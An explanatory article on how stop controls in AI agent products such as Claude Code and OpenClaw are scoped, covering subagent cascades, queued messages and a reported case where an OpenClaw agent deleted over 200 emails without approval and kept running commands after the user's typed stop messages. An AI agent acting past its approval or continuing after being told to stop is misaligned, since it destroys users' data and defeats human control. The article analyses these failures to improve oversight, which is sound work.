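# Scoped stop controls in AI agent products

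## What a stop control does and what its scope covers

An AI agent product is software in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as editing a codebase, filling in forms on a website or sorting an inbox. A stop control is any key, button, command or API call (a request from another program) that halts this work, whether or not the work can resume afterwards. Its scope is the running and waiting work that it halts. Agent products often run several tasks at once, so a person who wants to stop "it" may mean one, some or all of them.

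### How an agent product runs

The model in an agent product only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends it prompts, runs the actions it requests and can stop it. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it (November 2026). A model's request for an action, such as reading a file or running a shell command, is a tool call.

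*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final reply to the user. The harness executes each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final reply. Everything from the first model call to that reply is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is one conversation, including its history, queue and running work, and usually holds many turns.

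The harness, not the model, runs each command, so it can stop the work by killing the current command or not running the next one. The model also receives only what the harness puts in its prompt, so a message the user sends during a ten-minute test suite has no effect on the model until the harness includes it in a later call.

The main agent, which the user talks to, can hand parts of its task to subagents. A subagent is a separate agent run, usually with a fresh history. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic (November 2026), subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once, and a subagent that the main agent starts normally runs in the background while the conversation continues. OpenClaw, an agent that people can instruct through a chat app, allows nesting to five layers by default, according to OpenClaw's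 *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* (October 2026). In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex started subagents only on explicit request, and each agent had its own thread, which the user could open and inspect.

Commands can also outlast the step that started them. For example, a development server has to keep running while an agent tests against it. Claude Code gives such a command an ID and lets the conversation continue. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code also moves most commands to the background when they reach their time limit, instead of ending them. A session can therefore have commands running in the background that nobody deliberately put there.

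The message queue holds what the user sends while the agent is busy. Claude Code passes a queued message to the model as soon as the current tool calls finish, within the same turn. If messages are still waiting when the turn ends, Claude Code sends them automatically in the order the user typed them.

### The two routes a stop can take

A user can type "stop" in the chat or press a key, and the two inputs work differently. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (November 2026) describes both. The Esc key cancels the running tool call at once. A typed message joins the queue, and if tool calls are running, the model reads it only after they finish.

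A typed stop, a stop order sent as an ordinary chat message, depends on the model. The harness has to deliver the message, and the model has to read it, work out what it covers and comply by producing the right output, such as a final reply with no further tool calls or a tool call that cancels something. If any of these steps fails, work can continue. In February 2026, an OpenClaw user wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone as it deleted her inbox (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

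A stop key or command goes to the harness, which carries it out without going through the model, so the model cannot misread the order or decide to finish the current step first. The halt may still be delayed or fail. OpenClaw treats an incomplete cancellation as an error and tells the user how many subagents stopped and how many did not. Stopping also does not undo work already done. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but it has no equivalent for changes to a remote database or a deployment.

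A typed command does not always go through the model. When OpenClaw users type `/stop` into the chat, the harness acts on it. In Claude Code, users can invoke both built-in commands and bundled skills with a slash, so they cannot tell from the slash alone which kind they are running. Built-in commands run fixed logic, while bundled skills give the model a prompt and let it organise the work.

The routes can also combine. Claude has a tool for stopping a subagent, so a user might type "stop the research" and leave the model to decide which subagent that means. The harness then cancels that subagent using ordinary software, but the choice of target still depends on how the model interprets the request.

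Delivering a typed "stop" faster does not make it a stop control. Since version 2.1.275, Claude Code users have been able to press Ctrl+Enter to send queued messages without waiting. Since version 2.1.281, doing so also moves any running shell command or subagent to the background if possible, where it keeps running while the model reads the message. The model reads "stop" sooner, but the command the user wanted to end may still be running.

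### Interrupt, pause, cancel-subtask and stop-all

An interrupt stops the current turn immediately and keeps the session open. In Claude Code, pressing Esc is an interrupt. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* (May 2026) specifies that Esc stops the current response or tool call and that the agent keeps the work done so far. The user can then give a new instruction in the same conversation.

A pause holds work in a state from which it can resume. Pausing requires more from the harness than stopping does, because a command cut off halfway may or may not have taken effect. OpenClaw has something close to a pause, though it is triggered by a restart and not by the user. When the process that hosts its agents restarts, interrupted subagents can resume in their saved sessions if the harness can restore the original user's authority, and they check any uncertain tool results before continuing. An explicit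 Stop is final and does not trigger this recovery.

A cancel-subtask control ends one delegated or background task without affecting the rest. Claude Code users can stop a single subagent from the task list, and xAI's undated *Keyboard Shortcuts* page lists a key that kills the selected background task.

A stop-all control halts every agent in a stated group, so its effect depends on which agents that group includes. In May 2026, pressing Ctrl+X Ctrl+K in Claude Code, then pressing it again within three seconds to confirm, killed all background subagents running in the current session. A user with two sessions open would have to do this in each. A company administrator might want a stop-all control that covers every agent in the organisation.

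### What a scope has to specify

The name of a control rarely settles everything about its scope. A full specification has to cover five things:

- Which agent the stop targets. This can depend on what is on the screen. In Claude Code (November 2026), a message typed while a subagent's transcript is open goes to that subagent, whereas `/clear` and `/compact` still act on the main conversation.

- Whether the stop cascades, meaning that it passes from an agent to the subagents below it. OpenClaw's programming interface allows both. Its `chat.abort` call cancels a run and its descendants when the caller supplies that run's ID, and leaves the subagents alone when the caller supplies none. A cascade also has to deal with subagents that are waiting to start, or they may begin work as the others end.

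- Whether the stop includes background commands. In Claude Code, a background command that a foreground subagent started ends with that subagent's run, even if the run was cut short. A background subagent can leave a command running past the end of its own turn. OpenClaw's Stop cleans up ordinary commands belonging to the subagents it selects but spares commands that an agent deliberately started as background work.

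- Whether the stop drops queued messages. Esc in Claude Code does not. The harness keeps the queue and sends it right away, so new work can follow an interrupt immediately. OpenClaw's session-wide abort call clears queued follow-ups only if the caller asks for this.

- Whether the work may restart later. A finished subagent's result normally goes back to the agent that requested it, and this can set off more work. OpenClaw's Stop therefore also retires the pending deliveries for the work it covers. In Claude Code, the model can restart a subagent that it stopped itself by sending it a message. If the user stopped the subagent, the harness refuses that message and tells the model about the cancellation, although the refusal is not permanent.

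These choices are largely independent. A control might stop every subagent and still leave a server running, or clear the queue without stopping any subagent.

### One "stop", several readings

Suppose a main agent is editing code. Subagent A is researching a software library, and its own subagent, A1, is reading part of the documentation. Subagent B has started a test server as a background command. The user has also asked for a changelog update, and that message is in the queue. The user now says "stop".

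There are at least six reasonable readings:

| What the user may mean | Main agent | A and A1 | B | Test server | Queued message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop this edit | Abandons the edit, continues the task | Continue | Continues | Keeps running | Goes to the main agent |
| End the current turn | Stops | Continue | Continues | Keeps running | Starts a new turn |
| Stop the research | Continues | Stop | Continues | Keeps running | Goes to the main agent |
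| Stop all the agents | Stops | Stop | Stops | Keeps running | Stays in the queue |
| Stop everything | Stops | Stop | Stops | Stops | Drops out of the queue |
| Hold everything for now | Pauses | Pause | Pauses | Keeps running, ready for later | Stays in the queue |

The circumstances make some of these meanings more likely than others. A user who has seen the agent change the wrong function probably wants to stop the edit. Someone worried about the bill may mostly want to stop A and A1, and someone who needs the server's network port for another program wants the server shut down. A user leaving for the day could mean either of the last two rows, which could lead to very different results by the next morning.

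Reading the stop too narrowly leaves unwanted work running. If it only ends the main agent's turn, A continues, and its findings may later bring the main agent back to the same task. The changelog request could also start a new turn immediately. Reading the stop too broadly halts A's research and causes any tests that need the server to fail.

A1 is easy to miss. If a stop ends A without cascading, A1 keeps reading documentation. In some configurations of Claude Code (November 2026), a nested subagent that outlasts its parent delivers its result to the main conversation, so research the user thought they had stopped could still appear there.

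With a typed stop, the model has to choose among these readings based on the wording and the conversation so far. Claude Code keeps a subagent's tool calls out of the main agent's history and returns a summary at the end, so the main agent's model may have no record in its prompt that A1 exists. The user may still be able to see A1, because the terminal displays nested subagents as a tree below the input box.

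The harness is better placed to do this because it keeps track of the runs it has started. A button labelled "Stop research agent and its subagents" would identify A and A1, and the harness could cancel both without involving the model. The designer sets the scope in advance, and the user selects it by pressing the button. A button labelled only "Stop" also moves the decision to the harness, but the user may not know which row of the table the designer intended.

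If the interface fixes the scope, does the model still have to interpret anything when the harness cancels the work, or when it next calls the model with an unfinished task in its history and perhaps a new message from the user?

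## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: typed stop messages that did not halt the agent

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the OpenClaw user who tried to stop the inbox deletion from her phone but could not. She posted about it on X on 23 February 2026, with screenshots that show the exact wording of her messages. OpenClaw's source code is public, so readers can check which of those messages the harness would have recognised as a stop command.

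### The sequence of events

OpenClaw ran on Yue's Mac mini, and she sent it instructions from a messaging app on her phone. She had used the same workflow on a "toy inbox" for weeks without trouble, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and instructed it not to act until she told it to.

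The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Willison's weblog describes a screenshot of the chat in which the agent posted the shell commands it ran, with comments. One comment described a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on a keep list. Another read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

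At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands.

Yue then ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a later screenshot in which she told the agent that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". Doing so shut down the harness and presumably also stopped the archiving she had approved for the other accounts.

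This account comes entirely from Yue's own posts. AIChief's *Meta AI researchers inbox overrun by rogue agent* reports that TechCrunch could not independently verify the details, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real.

### Yue's explanation: compaction

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. In compaction, the harness replaces older parts of a long session's history with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If so, the model was working from a summary that omitted her instruction to wait for approval.

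When another X user suggested that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such line she could find beforehand. She added that she might have missed one and had not figured that part out yet.

In the screenshots that Windows Central describes, the agent admitted violating Yue's instruction, apologised and reported saving a "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. It wrote this afterwards in reply to a complaint, so it is weak evidence of what caused the failure. The saved rule is another instruction for the model to follow, and would not give Yue a way to halt the agent if it failed again.

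Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after 6:01, because Yue sent her stop messages while it was already deleting.

### Why the messages did not halt the agent

The screenshot shows only that Yue sent the stop messages and that the commands continued. The model may not have received the messages until later. Most coverage says the agent "ignored" her, which suggests that the model read the messages and carried on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, uses that word, and so does Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises TechCrunch's report.

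OpenClaw's harness could already catch a typed stop message before it reached the model. OpenClaw's commit (a recorded change to the source code) *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, which later extended this check, includes the old code. The harness removed surrounding spaces from a message, converted it to lower case and compared it with six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". If the whole message was one of these words or the command `/stop`, the harness aborted the run itself.

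None of Yue's four messages was on that list. The harness lowercased "STOP OPENCLAW" to "stop openclaw", which does not match "stop". Unless she was running modified code, the harness would have treated all four messages as ordinary chat.

An X user made much the same point to Yue at the time, saying that a plain "stop" would have aborted whatever the agent was doing. PC Gamer quoted the reply and noted that her screenshots show several variations of "stop" but never the word on its own. The X user also advised repeating "stop" if several tasks were queued, though according to OpenClaw's documentation before the change, a single `/stop` already cleared the session's queued follow-ups.

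What happened to an ordinary message sent during a run depended on the queue mode, a setting that users could change. openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw (a separate project built from its code), has a copy of the older queue documentation. Yue's messages would have fared differently under each of the main modes:

- In `collect`, the default, the harness held messages until the current run ended and then combined them into one new turn. The model would have received "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" together, after it had finished deleting.

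- In `followup`, the messages would also have waited for the run to end.

- In `steer`, the harness would have added each message to the current run at the next break between tool calls and cancelled the calls still pending. The model would then have had to decide what to do.

- In `interrupt`, an older mode that the project had marked as legacy, any new message aborted the run. Yue's question at 6:00 would have been enough.

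If Yue was using the default queue mode, the model may not have seen her messages in time. The press accounts do not give her queue mode or her version of OpenClaw, and in `steer` mode the model could have read the messages and continued anyway. In either case, the harness had no instruction to halt.

The typing indicator may have made this harder to notice. In chat apps that support one, OpenClaw turned it on as soon as a message entered the queue, so a user who typed "stop" could see the agent apparently composing a reply before the model had received the message.

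### The stop phrases in release 2026.2.24

OpenClaw's developers added more stop phrases within days. Openclaw Newsletter lists them under release 2026.2.24, which was out by 25 February. The commit added phrases such as "stop openclaw", "stop agent", "stop current action", "stop don't do anything" and "please stop". The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list the exact phrase "do not do that" and stop words in nine more languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic.

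Before comparing a message with the list, the new code still trims spaces from the ends and converts the text to lower case. It now also turns curly apostrophes into straight ones, reduces repeated spaces to one and removes punctuation from the end. "Stop openclaw!!!" becomes "stop openclaw", and a phone's automatic curly apostrophe no longer prevents a match on "stop don't do anything". The harness then checks whether the entire remaining text is on the list.

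The developers deliberately kept this whole-message rule, which the release notes call "strict standalone matching". A rule that matched "stop" anywhere in a message would abort the run when someone wrote "don't stop until the tests pass" or "add a stop in Lyon to the itinerary".

It was less clear which phrases should count. Before the change, one of the project's automated tests required that "stop please" should not trigger an abort. The commit reversed this, but it also included a test requiring that "do not do that" should not trigger one. The developers had reversed that too by the time of the release.

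Yue's post very probably prompted the change, although the commit and the release notes do not mention her. The new list contains all three of her orders word for word, including the unusual "stop don't do anything", and the tests include "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) gives the purpose only as catching "emergency stop messages" more reliably.

### Five messages through the matcher

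The table shows what receives each message under the old and new code if the user sends it while an agent is working through an inbox.

| Message | Text the harness compares | Before 2026.2.24 | In 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" | stop openclaw | Goes to the model | Harness aborts the run |
| "Do not do that" | do not do that | Goes to the model | Harness aborts the run |
| "Please do not do that" | please do not do that | Goes to the model | Goes to the model |
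| "Stop deleting the March emails" | stop deleting the march emails | Goes to the model | Goes to the model |
| "wait" | wait | Harness aborts the run | Harness aborts the run |

Adding "please" to "do not do that" prevents a match, as a later set of OpenClaw tests confirms, although "please stop" does match. In the February code, "Stop, don't do anything" also fails because the harness removes punctuation only from the end of a message, which leaves the comma in place. "Stop stop stop", "stop it", "stop everything" and "cancel" fail because they are not on the list. The tests also specify that `/abort` does not match, even though "abort" does.

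"Stop deleting the March emails" is the clearest of the five orders because the user names the work to stop and implies that the rest can continue. It goes to the model because no fixed list of stop phrases could include every such sentence. In February, under the default queue mode, the model would have received it only after the run ended, when all the March emails might already have been deleted.

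A typed stop message would now reach the model sooner. April's release, 2026.4.29, made steering the default, according to changelogs-info (2026). According to OpenClaw's current queue documentation, running tools finish first, and the model then sees the message before its next decision. If the agent has requested several tool calls in sequence, the harness can skip any that have not started, except the first. It does not skip calls in a parallel batch. This helps if the agent is deleting emails a few at a time, but if a single shell command is looping through the whole March folder, the loop finishes before the model sees the message.

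The opposite problem is that a harmless "wait" can stop the agent. Someone might type it before adding "the invoices are in another folder", and the harness aborts the run before the second message arrives. It also clears the queue and stops the session's subagents, so the user loses an earlier queued request for a packing list. In October 2026, OpenClaw's *FAQ* no longer listed "wait" as a stop phrase. The February documentation did, so the developers have probably removed it.

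### One scope for every phrase

Phrase matching determines whether the harness or the model handles a stop order, but not which work the user meant to stop. According to the February documentation, `/stop` and the standalone phrases all aborted the current run, cleared the session's queued follow-ups and stopped any subagents the session had started.

Some of the stop phrases sound narrower than their effect. A user who sends "stop current action" might expect the agent to drop one step and continue with the task, but also loses the queued messages and the subagents. "Stop run" and "stop agent" have identical results because the harness checks only whether the phrase is on the list. It doesn't use the words "action", "run" or "agent" to choose what to stop.

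The same applies to Yue's "Do not do that". She had asked the agent to archive mail from other accounts, so she could have meant only that it should leave this inbox alone. Under the new code, the message would have ended the whole run, including any approved archiving. That would have been worth it for her, because restarting the archiving is easier than recovering deleted mail.

A matched phrase can also stop less than the user wants. According to the October 2026 FAQ, users who want to stop a background process that the agent started through its command tool should ask the agent to run a kill command with the process's session ID. The user has to know the ID, and the request goes through the model again.

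A user who wants to end only the March deletions therefore has two options in the chat. They can send a listed phrase, which also halts the rest of the run, the queue and the subagents. Or they can describe what to stop in ordinary words, which could spare the other work but depends on the model to carry out the request.

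## OpenClaw's later stop commands: one run, one subagent or the whole session

In February 2026, every stop phrase OpenClaw recognised applied to the current run, the session's queue and its subagents. By October 2026, it had separate commands for stopping one run, one queued message or a whole session, and detailed rules about which subagents also stop.

The harness carries out these commands through its Gateway, a long-running process that hosts the agents. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, the command line, the web interface and the phone and desktop apps all connect to it. These apps can therefore offer a button for any of the Gateway's stop calls, while someone messaging the agent from a chat app mostly has `/stop` and the stop phrases.

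### Stopping one run

Every run has an ID. When a program passes the main agent's run ID to `chat.abort`, the Gateway stops that run, the subagents it started and all the subagents below them, according to OpenClaw in October 2026. `sessions.abort` does much the same when given a run ID. Neither call affects other turns in the session or clears the session's queue.

The cascade covers only the subagents that belong to that run. Suppose the main agent started research agent A in response to one message, and the user then asked for a code edit in another. Stopping the edit by its run ID should leave A running, because A belongs to the earlier run.

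OpenClaw has a type of subagent, the collector, for large batches of similar tasks. By default, the Gateway accepts up to 50 collectors in a group and runs 32 at once, which can leave 18 waiting. A stop ends the 32 running collectors and keeps the other 18 from starting.

Stopping the main agent's run shuts down the test server if subagent B started it as an ordinary command, even if B's model has already finished. The server keeps running if B used the option `background: true`, which marks a command as deliberate background work. B's model sets this option in its tool call, so the user may not know whether stopping the run will shut down the server.

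If a stop arrives after the run has finished and the Gateway finds no matching work, `sessions.abort` still succeeds and returns the status `no-active-run`, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol session control* (October 2026). If the Gateway had recovered that run after a restart, the call does not stop the run's subagents. An app that displayed "Stopped" after every successful call would mislead the user in these cases.

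### Cancelling one queued message

A queued message has its own run ID. Cancelling that ID removes only that message, and the active run and the rest of the queue continue. In the standing example, the user could withdraw the changelog request without interrupting the edit.

The Gateway keeps the text and attachments of a withdrawn message but marks it as cancelled. Other devices connected to the session can then discard their copies instead of sending the message again.

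Using this command by mistake does less harm than using the others by mistake, because the work has not started. There is no half-finished edit to inspect, and the user can send the request again.

### Stopping the whole session

Three commands stop a session's work without a run ID, and each treats the subagents or the queue differently:

- `chat.abort` without a run ID stops the session's own runs, including any that the Gateway has accepted but not yet started. It does not cascade, so A, A1 and B continue.

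- `sessions.abort` without a run ID stops the session's runs and also requests cancellation of the subagents at every depth. It keeps queued messages unless the caller adds `clearQueued: true`. That option has no effect on a session whose key is `global`.

- `/stop` stops the session's work, clears its queues and cancels all its active subagents. A user can type it in the chat.

Calling `chat.abort` without a run ID stops every run in the session but none of their subagents. A programmer might not expect that leaving out the ID narrows the scope as well as widening it.

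Archiving a session also stops its work. The Gateway first blocks new work, then cancels the session's active and queued work and waits for it to end. If any step fails, the session stays unarchived and the caller gets an error. The Gateway does not allow an agent's main session to be archived, so archiving cannot replace `/stop` there.

### Stopping one subagent or all of them

In February 2026, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* listed a chat command for stopping subagents, `/subagents kill`, which users followed with a subagent's ID, its number in the list or `all`. Killing one subagent also stopped its children, and `/subagents kill all` stopped every subagent the session had started. Neither form was meant to stop the main agent. OpenClaw still documented the command in version 2026.5.7.

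By 25 October 2026, OpenClaw had removed all the `/subagents kill` commands, along with the commands for messaging, redirecting or starting subagents. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent slash command* lists only `list`, `log` and `info`, which let the user look at subagents but not control them.

The main agent's own tool for managing subagents changed at least twice. OpenClaw says an earlier version could kill one subagent or all of them. For version 2026.6.9, it documented only a list function. OpenClaw's October documentation describes a tool that can "list or cancel background work in this session tree".

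A user who wanted to stop only the research in late 2026 therefore had three main options:

- Open A's page in the web interface and press Stop. According to the November 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, this works if the Gateway reports a run that it can abort and the user has sufficient access to the session.

- Ask the main agent to cancel A. The main agent's model then has to identify A and call its tool.

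- Use a program that passes A's run ID to `sessions.abort`, which accepts a run ID alone if the Gateway can match it to a session. By the cascade rule, A1 should stop too.

This looks like a loss for chat app users. In February, `/subagents kill 1` went straight to the harness and left the rest of the session running. Without it, users can either send `/stop`, which halts everything in the session except commands deliberately run in the background, or ask the model to stop the right subagent.

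The number of subagents that a user might need to stop has grown. The May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* gives a default nesting depth of one, so A could not have started A1 unless the user had changed a setting. Each session could have up to five active subagents. In October, OpenClaw allowed five layers by default. With the same limit per session, the theoretical maximum is 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents, not counting collectors. A real machine would probably run out of resources long before that, but even a few dozen are too many to cancel one at a time.

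### The commands applied to the standing example

In the table's scenario, the main agent's current run started A and B. A then started A1, and B started the test server with `background: true`. The changelog request is waiting in the queue.

| Command | Main agent | A and A1 | B | Test server | Changelog request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the changelog request by its run ID | Continues | Continue | Continues | Keeps running | Removed |
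| Cancel A by its run ID | Continues | Stop | Continues | Keeps running | Stays in the queue |
| `chat.abort` or `sessions.abort` with the main agent's run ID | Stops | Stop | Stops | Keeps running | Stays in the queue |
| `chat.abort` without a run ID | Stops | Continue | Continues | Keeps running | Presumably stays in the queue |
| `sessions.abort` without a run ID | Stops | Stop | Stops | Keeps running | Stays in the queue |
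| `sessions.abort` without a run ID, with `clearQueued: true` | Stops | Stop | Stops | Keeps running | Removed |
| `/stop` | Stops | Stop | Stops | Keeps running | Removed |

The commands cover several of the things a user might mean by "stop". `chat.abort` without a run ID ends the current turn but not the delegated work. Cancelling A ends the research. `sessions.abort` stops all the agents and can keep the changelog request for later.

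`/stop` comes closest to "stop everything", but the user still has to shut down the test server separately. No command makes the main agent drop the edit and continue with the rest of the task. No command pauses the work either, so a user who wants to continue tomorrow has to stop the agents and give them new instructions then.

### When the main agent finishes or times out

Only a stop cascades. If the main agent finishes its turn normally, A, A1 and B continue.

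OpenClaw's way of delegating work depends on subagents continuing after the main agent's turn ends. The call that starts a subagent returns without waiting for the result. The main agent can then call `sessions_yield`, which ends its turn so that the subagent's result can arrive as the next message. If ending the turn cancelled the subagents, subagent A would stop as soon as the main agent began to wait for it.

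The case for letting subagents continue after a timeout is weaker. The main agent's time limit applies to its own run, and a subagent may be close to finishing when that limit expires. But a user who set the limit to control costs might expect it to cover subagents too. In May 2026, subagents had no time limit by default, so they could keep spending money long after the main agent timed out.

Closing an app or giving up on a reply does not stop the work either, because the Gateway continues with any message it has already accepted.

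### Partial and refused stops

`/stop` reports how many of the session's subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. If it stops A and A1 but fails to stop B, it reports two stopped and one failed, and treats the whole result as an error. Someone who saw only "Stopped" might leave their desk while B was still running.

A subagent still counts as stopped even if the cleanup after its cancellation fails. The user sees the cleanup error separately. Some processes may still be running when the Gateway replies, because cleanup can take longer than the request.

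The Gateway deliberately refuses to cancel a subagent unless it can establish which agent owns it and the recorded session is still current. Without these checks, a stop meant for an old subagent could cancel newer work that now uses the same session key. If the records conflict, the Gateway reports that it found the run but did not kill it, and explains why. When it is stopping several subagents at once, it continues with the others.

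The Gateway can also refuse `/stop` because the conversation has moved to another branch. An OpenClaw session can have several branches, each a different continuation of the same conversation. Suppose a user has a session open on a phone and a laptop, and switches branches on the laptop while the phone still shows the old one. If the user then sends `/stop` from the phone, the phone can include the ID of the last entry it displays. The Gateway compares this ID with the active branch and, because they don't match, returns the error `active-leaf-changed`.

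This protects work that the user cannot see on the phone, but it also means an agent may keep running after the user tells it to stop. The check applies only if the app includes the entry's ID, so a developer could skip the check for an emergency button by leaving the ID out.

If the branch changes while the Gateway is cancelling subagents, the Gateway refuses to cancel any more. Subagents that have already accepted the cancellation still stop. The user may then have to decide which of the remaining subagents to keep.

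By November, `chat.abort` had a similar check. According to the later copy of OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol session control*, a program can send the session ID with the run ID, and the Gateway rejects the stop if another conversation has since replaced that session. The October documentation did not describe this option for `chat.abort`.

### Work that could start again after a stop

When the user presses Stop, a subagent may have just finished, with its result still on the way to the main agent. If delivery fails, the Gateway normally retries after about 15 seconds and keeps trying for up to 30 minutes. A stop cancels these retries too, and the Gateway does not restart them under a new run ID. The stop does not delete the findings, so the user can still read them or give the main agent a new instruction based on them.

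After the Gateway restarts, interrupted subagents may resume, but explicitly stopped ones do not. Before resuming work, the Gateway checks the user's current role, device and access rights. If the user has changed the shared password or token, it does not resume work that started under the old one.

OpenClaw already resumed interrupted subagents before October. According to the May 2026 copy of its *Sub-agents*, the harness sent an interrupted subagent a message telling it to resume, and stopped automatic recovery if the same subagent repeatedly got stuck.

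These rules matter to anyone who stops an agent by killing its processes on the host, as Summer Yue did. In the October version, the Gateway can recover a subagent even after a forced kill if the saved session still identifies the exact run and no newer work has taken it over. Unfinished turns of the main agent can also continue after a restart. Killing the processes would halt an inbox deletion immediately, but less lastingly than a successful `/stop`, because the deletion could resume when OpenClaw starts again.

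In November, the Gateway applied a narrower rule to queued messages, carrying them over a restart only if it had recorded them during an orderly shutdown. The changelog request could therefore still run after a planned restart but remain inactive after a crash.

### Similar commands with different scopes

The separate calls are useful to developers because an app could have one button for "Stop this answer" and another for "Stop all agents and clear the queue". The Gateway could carry out either without using a model to interpret the request. Only the developer has to learn the rules for each call, since users can choose by reading the button labels.

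That benefit disappears if the app labels its button "Stop". In February 2026, OpenClaw listed both clicking Stop and typing `/stop` as ways to abort a run in the web interface. The button called `chat.abort`, while the Gateway handled the typed command separately. Under the October rules, a button that called `chat.abort` without a run ID would leave A and B running. If it supplied the main agent's run ID, A and B would stop, but the changelog request would remain. Typing `/stop` would stop the agents and remove the request.

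The same uncertainty affects the Stop button on a subagent's page. If the button sends A's run ID, A1 should stop too, but if it sends only A's session, A1 may continue. A user who is worried about costs cannot tell from the button whether A1 will stop, and may not have time to find out.

Some of the names are easy to confuse. `chat.abort` and `sessions.abort` can both stop a whole session, but only `sessions.abort` also stops the subagents. `sessions.steer`, a name that OpenClaw is phasing out, aborts the current turn and starts a new one, unlike the queue mode called `steer`.

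`clearQueued: true` is easier to understand because its name describes its effect. To control the cascade, a developer has to know which call to use and whether to include a run ID. A `stopSubagents` option would make that choice visible in the code and could also remind the developer to mention subagents on the button.

Users who know `/stop` from one product can misjudge what it does in another. In Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, `/stop` kills all running background processes, according to the company's *Slash Commands Reference*. OpenClaw's `/stop` leaves a process running if an agent started it with `background: true`. Someone who switches between the two could shut down a test server they still need, or leave one running that they meant to stop.

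## Claude Code: separate keys for the current turn and for background subagents

Claude Code users have a separate stop control for each of several scopes, whereas OpenClaw's chat users mostly have one broad `/stop`. Most of Claude Code's stop controls go directly to the harness. The drawback is that a key press doesn't indicate its scope, so users have to remember what each key stops.

| Control | What it halts | Date of documentation |
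|---|---|---|
| Esc | The current response or tool call | May and November 2026 |
| Ctrl+C | The current input or response | May and November 2026 |
| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, pressed twice | All background subagents in the session | May 2026 |
| `x` on a subagent's row | That subagent | November 2026 |
| `/tasks` | Any one background item the user picks | November 2026 |
| Ctrl+X in the agent view | One background session | November 2026 |
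| `/stop` | The background session that receives it | November 2026 |
| Exiting | The session and its background work, unless the user moves them to the background | November 2026 |

### Esc and Ctrl+C

Esc and Ctrl+C both interrupt the current turn, but Ctrl+C can also clear an unsent message. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, pressing Esc twice opened a menu for restoring the code or conversation to an earlier point, so a user pressing Esc repeatedly in a hurry could open the menu by accident. The second press does not stop any more work.

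Neither key appears to stop background subagents. Anthropic describes Esc as stopping only the current response or tool call, and background subagents had their own key.

This limit has mattered more since version 2.1.232, which turned on fork mode by default in terminal sessions, according to Anthropic. Fork mode lets Claude start subagents that inherit the whole conversation. While it is on, the main agent cannot wait for a subagent to finish, so the subagents it starts run in the background. With fork mode off, Claude can wait for a foreground subagent, and Esc presumably ends that subagent along with the turn. The new default therefore narrowed what Esc can stop, although the key did not change.

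Users who prefer one key with a wide scope can set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS` to `1`. Claude then waits for every subagent and command to finish, so Esc should be able to interrupt them. However, the user can no longer continue the conversation while a subagent works, and commands end when they reach their time limit instead of moving to the background.

The effect of Esc also depends on what is on the screen:

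- If a background subagent is asking for permission to run a tool, Esc denies that one call and the subagent continues, according to Anthropic (November 2026). A user alarmed by a request to delete a folder would prevent that deletion, but the subagent could try something else.

- If the user has selected a row in the list of subagents, Esc moves the cursor back to the prompt.

- If Claude has hit a subscription usage limit, Esc at an empty prompt cancels the automatic restart. Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code has by default waited for the limit to reset and then continued the task, so a session that looks stopped may start again hours later.

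### When a typed "stop" takes effect

Suppose the main agent is running a ten-minute test suite. The user wants the tests to end so that the agent can fix a broken import, and has queued the message "Stop the tests and fix the import". The next key press determines what happens, according to Anthropic (November 2026):

| Next key | The tests | When the model reads the message |
|---|---|---|
| None | Run to the end | When the tests finish |
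| Ctrl+Enter, version 2.1.281 or later | Move to the background and keep running | At once, in the same turn |
| Ctrl+Enter, versions 2.1.275 to 2.1.280 | Stop | At once, after the interrupt |
| Esc | Stop | At once, after the interrupt |

Since version 2.1.281, Ctrl+Enter no longer ends a running command, so a user who had learned to stop slow commands with it would now leave them running. The change helps someone who wants to add a detail without interrupting a test run, but not someone who wants to stop the tests.

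Ctrl+Enter still interrupts the turn if Claude is only writing a response, if the running work cannot move to the background, or if the user queued a shell command ahead of the messages. To predict whether the key will end anything, the user would have to know if any of these conditions applies.

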